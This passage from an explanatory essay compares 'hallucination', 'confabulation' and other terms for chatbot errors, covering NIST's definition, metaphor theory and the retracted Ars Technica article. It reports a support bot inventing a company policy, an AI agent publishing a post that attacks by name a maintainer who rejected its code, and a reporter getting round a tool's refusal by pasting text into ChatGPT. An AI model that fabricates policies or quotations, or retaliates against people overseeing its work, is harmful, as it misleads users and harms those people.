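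The word also doesn't distinguish the answers that should be rejected from the rest, and "confabulation" would have the same practical problem if every answer counted as one. An editor who finds an invented quotation still needs a name for what is wrong with it.

The research on gap-filling partly supports each side. Claude declined to name Michael Batkin's sport because his name was unfamiliar, so calling it "indifferent to the truth" is too simple. But a model trained to do well on benchmarks that reward guessing is in much the same position as the student who hasn't done the reading. Unlike "confabulation", "bullshit" therefore hints at why a chatbot fills a gap instead of admitting to it.

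### Three tests for a metaphor

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three metaphors. They start from a theory by George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, in which a metaphor uses a familiar subject, the source, to explain a less familiar one, the target. Someone who says "I'm a little rusty today" uses machines to explain the mind. Pantsar and Fabry describe three ways for a metaphor to fail:

- **The source and the target are too different.** "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out that a snake can kill.
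- **Nobody can map one onto the other.** They think "mathematics is poetry" fails because no one has given good grounds for matching features of poetry with features of mathematics. A mapping can be loose, and needn't cover everything, but there has to be one.
- **The source is unclear.** "Life is hell" explains little, because religions describe hell in very different ways and most people know more about life than about hell.

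They reply to Edwards that "confabulation", in its broad sense, covers stories told by patients with dementia, young children, and healthy adults in experiments on decision-making. Specialists disagree about what these cases have in common, so it is unclear what chatbot errors are being compared to. Edwards could avoid this problem by limiting the word to confabulated memories. His remark about a gap in someone's memory suggests that he had those in mind. But they argue that this narrower sense requires a person who seems to remember an event from their own past, and ChatGPT has no such past.

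They add that people confabulate largely to make sense of their own experiences and to convey that sense to others, and they know of no evidence that chatbots do anything similar.

| Metaphor | Similarity | Mapping | Clear source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Fails, because chatbots have no conscious perceptions | Fails, because perceiving is not producing language | Fails |
| Confabulation in the broad sense | Fails, because chatbots don't try to make sense of their experiences | Not disputed | Fails |
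| Confabulation of memories | Fails, because chatbots have no personal past | Not disputed | Passes |

"Hallucination" fails all three tests, while "confabulation" fails two at most. Pantsar and Fabry do not object to the mapping of "confabulation", presumably because a patient's story and a chatbot's answer are both pieces of language. Edwards claimed only that his word, though imperfect, was better than "hallucination", and by these tests he was right.

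Pantsar and Fabry also seem to apply the similarity test too strictly. They reject "confabulation" because a chatbot and a person are categorically different kinds of system, yet they treat "I'm a little rusty" as an informative metaphor, even though a person and a machine also differ in this way. The things a metaphor compares need to be alike only in the respects it is supposed to explain. A patient who confabulates is a fairly good comparison for warning users about false answers that are fluent, confident and not meant to deceive.

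Their two-step reply also leaves out a well-defined kind of confabulation that doesn't involve lost memories. *LLMs confabulate not hallucinate* (2023), a blog post published a few weeks before Edwards' article, mentions split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the hemispheres. When the hemisphere that doesn't control speech prompts an action, the other may invent a reason for it. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 looks a lot like this. The comparison is less useful for the lighthouse reference, which doesn't explain anything the program did.

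Pantsar and Fabry answer the charge of strictness well by noting that some people may not realize they are hearing a metaphor. People know that "I'm a little rusty" isn't literal, but users may come to believe that a chatbot really has beliefs and feelings. An imperfect comparison with a human mind is riskier when people are already inclined to take it literally.

Their argument about the everyday meanings of these words is less convincing. They point out that people understand even "pain" and "lying" in different ways, and conclude that "confabulation" is unlikely to have one shared meaning. By that standard, hardly any word for a mental state could work as a metaphor, yet people use such metaphors all the time without much confusion.

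### Doing without a metaphor

Pantsar and Fabry ask what anyone would lose by calling a chatbot's output "factually incorrect" or simply "wrong". Usama Fayyad, who directs an AI institute at Northeastern University, similarly suggests in the university's *What are AI chatbots actually doing when they 'hallucinate'* that "the model made an error" is more precise. Edwards, however, wanted a metaphor because, he wrote, generative AI was so new that the public needed comparisons with familiar ideas to understand it.

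A plain word like "wrong" doesn't show what kind of error a chatbot made. An out-of-date population figure and a reference to a nonexistent paper are both wrong, but a reader would check them differently. "Made-up" keeps this distinction without using a psychiatric term.

The linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie argue in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026) that software cannot "make up" facts, make "mistakes" or lie. They cite the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who in 1976 criticized researchers for giving a program's main loop a name like "UNDERSTAND". He recommended calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that it understood something.

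Their June follow-up, *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026), recommends replacing "hallucination" with "undesirable output". In their view, the same probabilistic process produces all of a model's text, and only its readers can tell desirable output from undesirable. They admit that some of their substitutes are clunky, such as "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for "AI agent", but think a little awkwardness may be useful if it makes people stop and consider what the technology does.

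"Undesirable output" avoids a comparison with the human mind, but it is too broad to replace "hallucination". Pantsar and Fabry distinguish garbled language, false statements and offensive content, all of which are undesirable. The phrase can also be too narrow, since a user may welcome a false answer that confirms their opinion. The language columnist Ben Zimmer (2024) mentions another alternative, "synthesized ungrounded text", in *Slang Sense of "Catfishing"*. It is a mouthful, as he concedes, but it describes the problem, which is that nothing supports the text.

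Zimmer also quotes Bender's worry that "hallucination" makes light of a serious mental health symptom. The same objection applies to Edwards' word, since confabulation is also a symptom.

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), argue that many AI terms combine a narrow technical meaning with a looser human one. Researchers can defend such a term by its technical definition even when other people take it as a claim about minds. This criticism of "hallucination" could soon apply to "confabulation" as well, since Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues have each given that word a technical definition.

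### Whether the word affects readers

Most of these arguments assume that the choice of word changes how people understand chatbots or how much they trust them. No experiment seems to have tested this directly. Researchers could give similar groups of readers the same warning, changing only the term ("hallucinate", "confabulate", "lie" or "make errors"), and count how many in each group look up a reference before using it.

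The closest evidence is research Bender and Inie mention, in which people associated "artificial intelligence" with greater competence than "decision support systems", "sophisticated statistical models" or even "machine learning". A label can evidently change people's impressions. But a name for a whole system may affect people differently from a name for its errors, and an impression of competence doesn't show how carefully someone will check an answer.

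There is some evidence that warnings help. In an online experiment with 419 people, researchers used GPT-3.5 to produce accurate, slightly false and seriously false answers. Participants who were warned about such errors rated the false answers as less accurate than unwarned participants did. This supports Willison's view that telling users about the problem should come first. The experiment didn't compare different wordings, so it doesn't support his choice of the word "lie".

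*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) summarizes user studies that link seeing AI as human-like to trusting and relying on it. It also argues that researchers make human-centered assumptions, for instance that an LLM has to reason in natural language. But chatbots' fluent answers could encourage such thinking even if everyone used neutral terms.

A more human manner does not always make people less careful. In another experiment, participants took a difficult quiz with help from a chatbot that sometimes gave false information. Those with a polite chatbot were modestly better at spotting the false information than those with a neutral one.

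## The word in use and the 2026 retraction

Institutions had to pick a word without waiting for experiments on readers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, picked "confabulation". In July 2024 it published *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a generative AI supplement to a general framework from 2023. The supplement, known as the generative AI profile, offers voluntary guidance to organizations that build or use generative AI. It lists twelve risks, with confabulation second, after help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

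### NIST's definition

NIST defines confabulation as the production of "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" that may mislead or deceive users. It gives "hallucinations" and "fabrications" as colloquial names for it. In a longer passage, NIST also includes output that diverges from the prompt or other input, and output that contradicts what the system produced earlier in the same context.

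NIST's definition is much broader than what Edwards described, and in practice it matches the widest sense of "hallucination." It covers a chatbot confidently repeating the myth that people use ten percent of their brains or giving a wrong letter count. It also covers the mistranslated sentence about Michael and the bookstore, because the translation diverges from the input.

NIST's explanation of the errors only partly matches Edwards'. It says confabulations are a natural result of the way generative models approximate the statistics of their training data, and it gives next-token prediction as the example. It adds that the same process can produce accurate statements. But the explanation doesn't mention gaps, so someone who learns the word from NIST doesn't learn Edwards' main reason for preferring it.

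NIST warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis or treatment. A chatbot may also back up a wrong answer with made-up reasoning or citations, which gives the user more reason to trust it. NIST notes that users can want invented content in pictures, sound and video, as did the researchers who "hallucinated" extra pixels in 1999.

Some commenters told NIST that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to something that isn't human, and a footnote treats this anthropomorphism as a risk in its own right. The footnote doesn't address whether "confabulation" has the same fault. That is a strange omission, because "confabulation" describes something only people do and is therefore at least as anthropomorphic as "fabrication", which can also mean manufacturing.

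There is no sign that NIST got the word from Edwards. Its section on confabulation does not link to his article, though it links to several studies, including the 2022 survey by Ji and colleagues, which uses "hallucination". Other writers had used "confabulation" for chatbot errors before he did.

NIST wrote the profile to carry out an executive order by President Biden. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile is still in use. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, which has news from as late as April 2026, still lists it, though the agency says there that it is revising the general framework. Security specialists also still work with the profile. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026), published in March, matches its recommendations to a catalog of security measures. The revision could still change the wording, and NIST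 doesn't use "confabulation" everywhere. In its introduction, NIST's draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) warns instead of "confident yet incorrect answers".

### A support bot's invented policy

Edwards kept using "confabulation" at Ars Technica. In April 2025 he reported on Cursor, an AI code editor made by the startup Anysphere. A developer had asked customer support why switching computers logged them out. A bot signing as "Sam" replied that this was expected behavior under a new policy, which did not exist. eWeek quotes the bot as saying that Cursor was "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature".

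Users complained on Reddit and the programmers' forum Hacker News, and several said they were canceling their subscriptions. A company representative then wrote on Reddit that the policy didn't exist and that customers could use Cursor on multiple machines. Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI Bot Causes a Mess After Inventing a Company Policy* (2025) compares the case to one from February 2024, in which Air Canada had to honor a refund policy its chatbot had made up.

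In his report, which also appears online as TNN Support's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar*, Edwards called the incident the latest case of "AI confabulations (also called 'hallucinations')". He described confabulation as "creative gap-filling", almost the same phrase he used in 2023.

The description fits this case well. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company's co-founder Michael Truell attributed the trouble partly to a bug in how the software managed sessions. The support bot presumably had no information explaining the bug, so it gave a reason that sounded like many real companies' rules. That reason resembles the ones split-brain patients invent.

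The incident gives less support to Edwards' claim that "hallucination" lets companies blame the model. The representative on Reddit used neither "hallucination" nor "confabulation". The post called the reply "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot", which is plain language but still attributes the error to the bot. Fortune's headline for Goldman (2025), *A customer support AI went rogue*, suggests more strongly than either psychiatric term that the bot has a will of its own.

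### Which word is more common in 2026

"Hallucination" is still the usual word, though the evidence is a set of consistent examples, not a count. NIST and Edwards both explained "confabulation" by adding the more familiar term, while writers who use "hallucination" rarely seem to think it needs explaining. The technology site The Register used "hallucinated" in its headline about Cursor. *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, a 2026 magazine article from the Casualty Actuarial Society, mentions "AI-hallucinated quotes" with no explanation beside the phrase. Even researchers who give "confabulation" a technical definition, such as Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues, use "hallucinations" in their titles, probably because people search for that word.

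The quotes that the actuaries' magazine mentions had appeared in Ars Technica, in an article that Edwards co-wrote.

### The retracted article

Scott Shambaugh is an engineer and volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing graphs. In February 2026 he declined a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he identified as an AI agent, meaning a language model set up to carry out tasks online. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and Shambaugh had prepared this task for beginners to learn from. A post then appeared on the agent's website accusing him by name of "gatekeeping".

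404 Media cautioned in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* that the public information did not show whether the agent had acted on its own. The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and called it a social experiment, according to the Longterm Wiki's copy of a post by Shambaugh.

Edwards and Kyle Orland, the site's senior gaming editor, covered the dispute in an article that Ars Technica published on Friday, February 13. The headline, which 404 Media quotes in full, called the agent's post a "hit piece". The article attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had not written. One read, "AI agents can research individuals, generate personalized narratives, and publish them online at scale".

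Shambaugh made the problem public in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, writing that Ars Technica had not contacted him and that the quotations "appear to be AI hallucinations themselves". He asked the site for a correction and an explanation.

Reports differ on how long the article stayed up. TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) puts the removal two days after publication. But MediaPost's *AI Goes Awry* (2026) quotes Ars Technica's notice, which lists publication at 2:40 p.m. on Friday and removal at 4:22 p.m. the same day, an hour and 42 minutes later. TheWrap may have used the date of the editor's statement, which came out on Sunday.

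In that statement, Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), editor-in-chief Ken Fisher wrote that the article had contained "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool" and called this a serious failure of the site's standards. Ars Technica allows AI-generated material only when it is clearly labeled and used for demonstration. Fisher wrote that a review of recent work had found no other problems and that the incident appeared to be isolated. He also apologized to readers and to Shambaugh. He did not name either writer, and he did not use the word "hallucination" or "confabulation".

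Edwards gave his own account on the social network Bluesky the same day. He took full responsibility, and wrote that Orland had no part in the error and that the two of them had written the article's text themselves. As TheWrap and Harrison Dupré, in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, report his statement, the error came about as follows:

1. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to pull exact passages from Shambaugh's post. He wanted them as references for an outline.
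2. The tool declined, because the post described harassment and the request ran into a content rule.
3. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. In the course of that exchange, he ended up with "a paraphrased version of Shambaugh's words rather than his actual words".
5. He put the sentences into the article as quotations and did not check them against the blog.

After he realized the mistake, he asked Ars Technica to take the article down.

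On February 27 the site's creative director, Aurich Lawson, closed the comment thread. He wrote that the review was complete, that the site had taken "the appropriate internal steps", and that it would publish a guide for readers on how it uses AI. He declined to discuss personnel. By the next day, Edwards' page on the site described him as a former reporter. Harrison Dupré then reported in the online magazine Futurism that Ars Technica had dismissed him. The site and its owner, Condé Nast, did not answer her questions, and Edwards told her he couldn't comment.

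### A gap or a paraphrase

Shambaugh and Edwards gave different explanations, and only Shambaugh's describes gap-filling. Shambaugh had blocked AI programs from reading his blog. He guessed that someone had asked ChatGPT or a similar tool for quotations, and that the tool couldn't open the page and produced plausible ones instead. If so, the tool made the same kind of error as in the lighthouse reference, but filled in for a missing blog post instead of a missing paper.

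In Edwards' account there was no gap, because he had pasted the text into ChatGPT and the exact words were in the input. He was also in a better position to know than Shambaugh, who made it clear that he was guessing. But Edwards' phrase "ended up with" leaves open whether ChatGPT presented the sentences as exact quotations or as a summary.

| What may have happened | Did ChatGPT have the blog post? | Where the falsehood arose | Does "confabulation" fit? |
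|---|---|---|---|
| The tool couldn't open the page and produced quotations anyway, as Shambaugh guessed | No | In the output | Yes, in Edwards' sense |
| ChatGPT reworded the post and presented the result as exact quotations | Yes | In the output | Only in a broad sense such as NIST's, because the output diverged from the input |
| ChatGPT summarized the post, and Edwards took the summary for quotations | Yes | In the article | No, because the output wasn't false |

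Fisher's statement that an AI tool generated the "fabricated quotations" fits the second row a little better, and Edwards' word "paraphrased" fits the third, but neither is precise enough to decide between them. "Paraphrased" is also milder than "invented", and comparing the quotations with the blog could show whether he was right to use it. A paraphrase should have the same meaning as a passage in the source. If some of the quotations matched no such passage, ChatGPT added ideas as well as changing the wording, and "paraphrased" would be too generous.

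The difference affects how to classify the case. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI incident monitor both list the retraction among failures involving AI. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026) describes the quotations as fabricated by an AI tool, in a summary that is also AI-generated. If the third row is correct, though, the program produced an ordinary summary, and the falsehood arose when quotation marks were put around its wording.

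### Edwards' own word for it

In his statement, Edwards acknowledged the irony of an AI reporter "being tripped up by AI hallucination". He was writing a short public apology, and "hallucination" is the word most readers know. In his report on Cursor, where he had more room, he used both terms. His choice in the apology is good evidence that "confabulation" hasn't replaced the older word, but it doesn't show which word describes chatbots better. Neither word fits his own account of what happened especially well.

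The statement also bears on his 2023 complaint that "hallucination" shifts blame to the model. "Tripped up by" gives the program an active role, but using the word "hallucination" didn't stop Edwards from accepting the blame in the same statement. The MediaPost commentary used neither metaphor and still concluded that AI technology can victimize editors and publishers. How a writer assigns responsibility seems to depend more on the whole sentence than on the name for the error.

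The episode doesn't refute the 2023 article, whose claims about gap-filling and the better metaphor don't depend on whether Edwards checked his quotations. One unverified article doesn't show how often chatbot errors come from gaps, and the research by Kalai, Kim and their colleagues is far better evidence on that.

The episode does count a little against the hope that understanding the problem protects people from it. Edwards had explained made-up output to the public three years earlier, and he worked for a site that, as Fisher pointed out, had covered the dangers of relying on AI for years. This is only one case, and many reporters who know the risk presumably do check. But if knowing that much didn't protect Edwards, a more accurate word for the problem is unlikely to protect other people.

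### The missing check

Ars Technica's rule on AI-generated material could not have caught this error unless someone also compared the quotations with the blog. A writer can label such material only if he knows he has it, and Edwards believed he had Shambaugh's words. His co-author, Orland, had the same limit: he wrote that he had always followed the rule "to the best of my knowledge at the time a story is published".

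An editor can easily check a quotation by searching for it in the original post. A match wouldn't show that the quotation is fair in context, but the lack of one would have been enough to stop this article. The more sophisticated methods would do worse at this. Semantic entropy ignores wording, so ten different rewordings of one of Shambaugh's sentences would score 0, the same as ten exact copies.

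Publication also made the falsehood harder for others to detect. Anyone who looked for the Washington Post article cited for the accusation against Jonathan Turley would have found nothing, which was a reason to doubt the story. But someone who looked up Shambaugh's false quotations on that Friday afternoon would have found them in a real article by two journalists. Shambaugh worried that the quotations were now part of the "persistent public record", a phrase he took from one of them.
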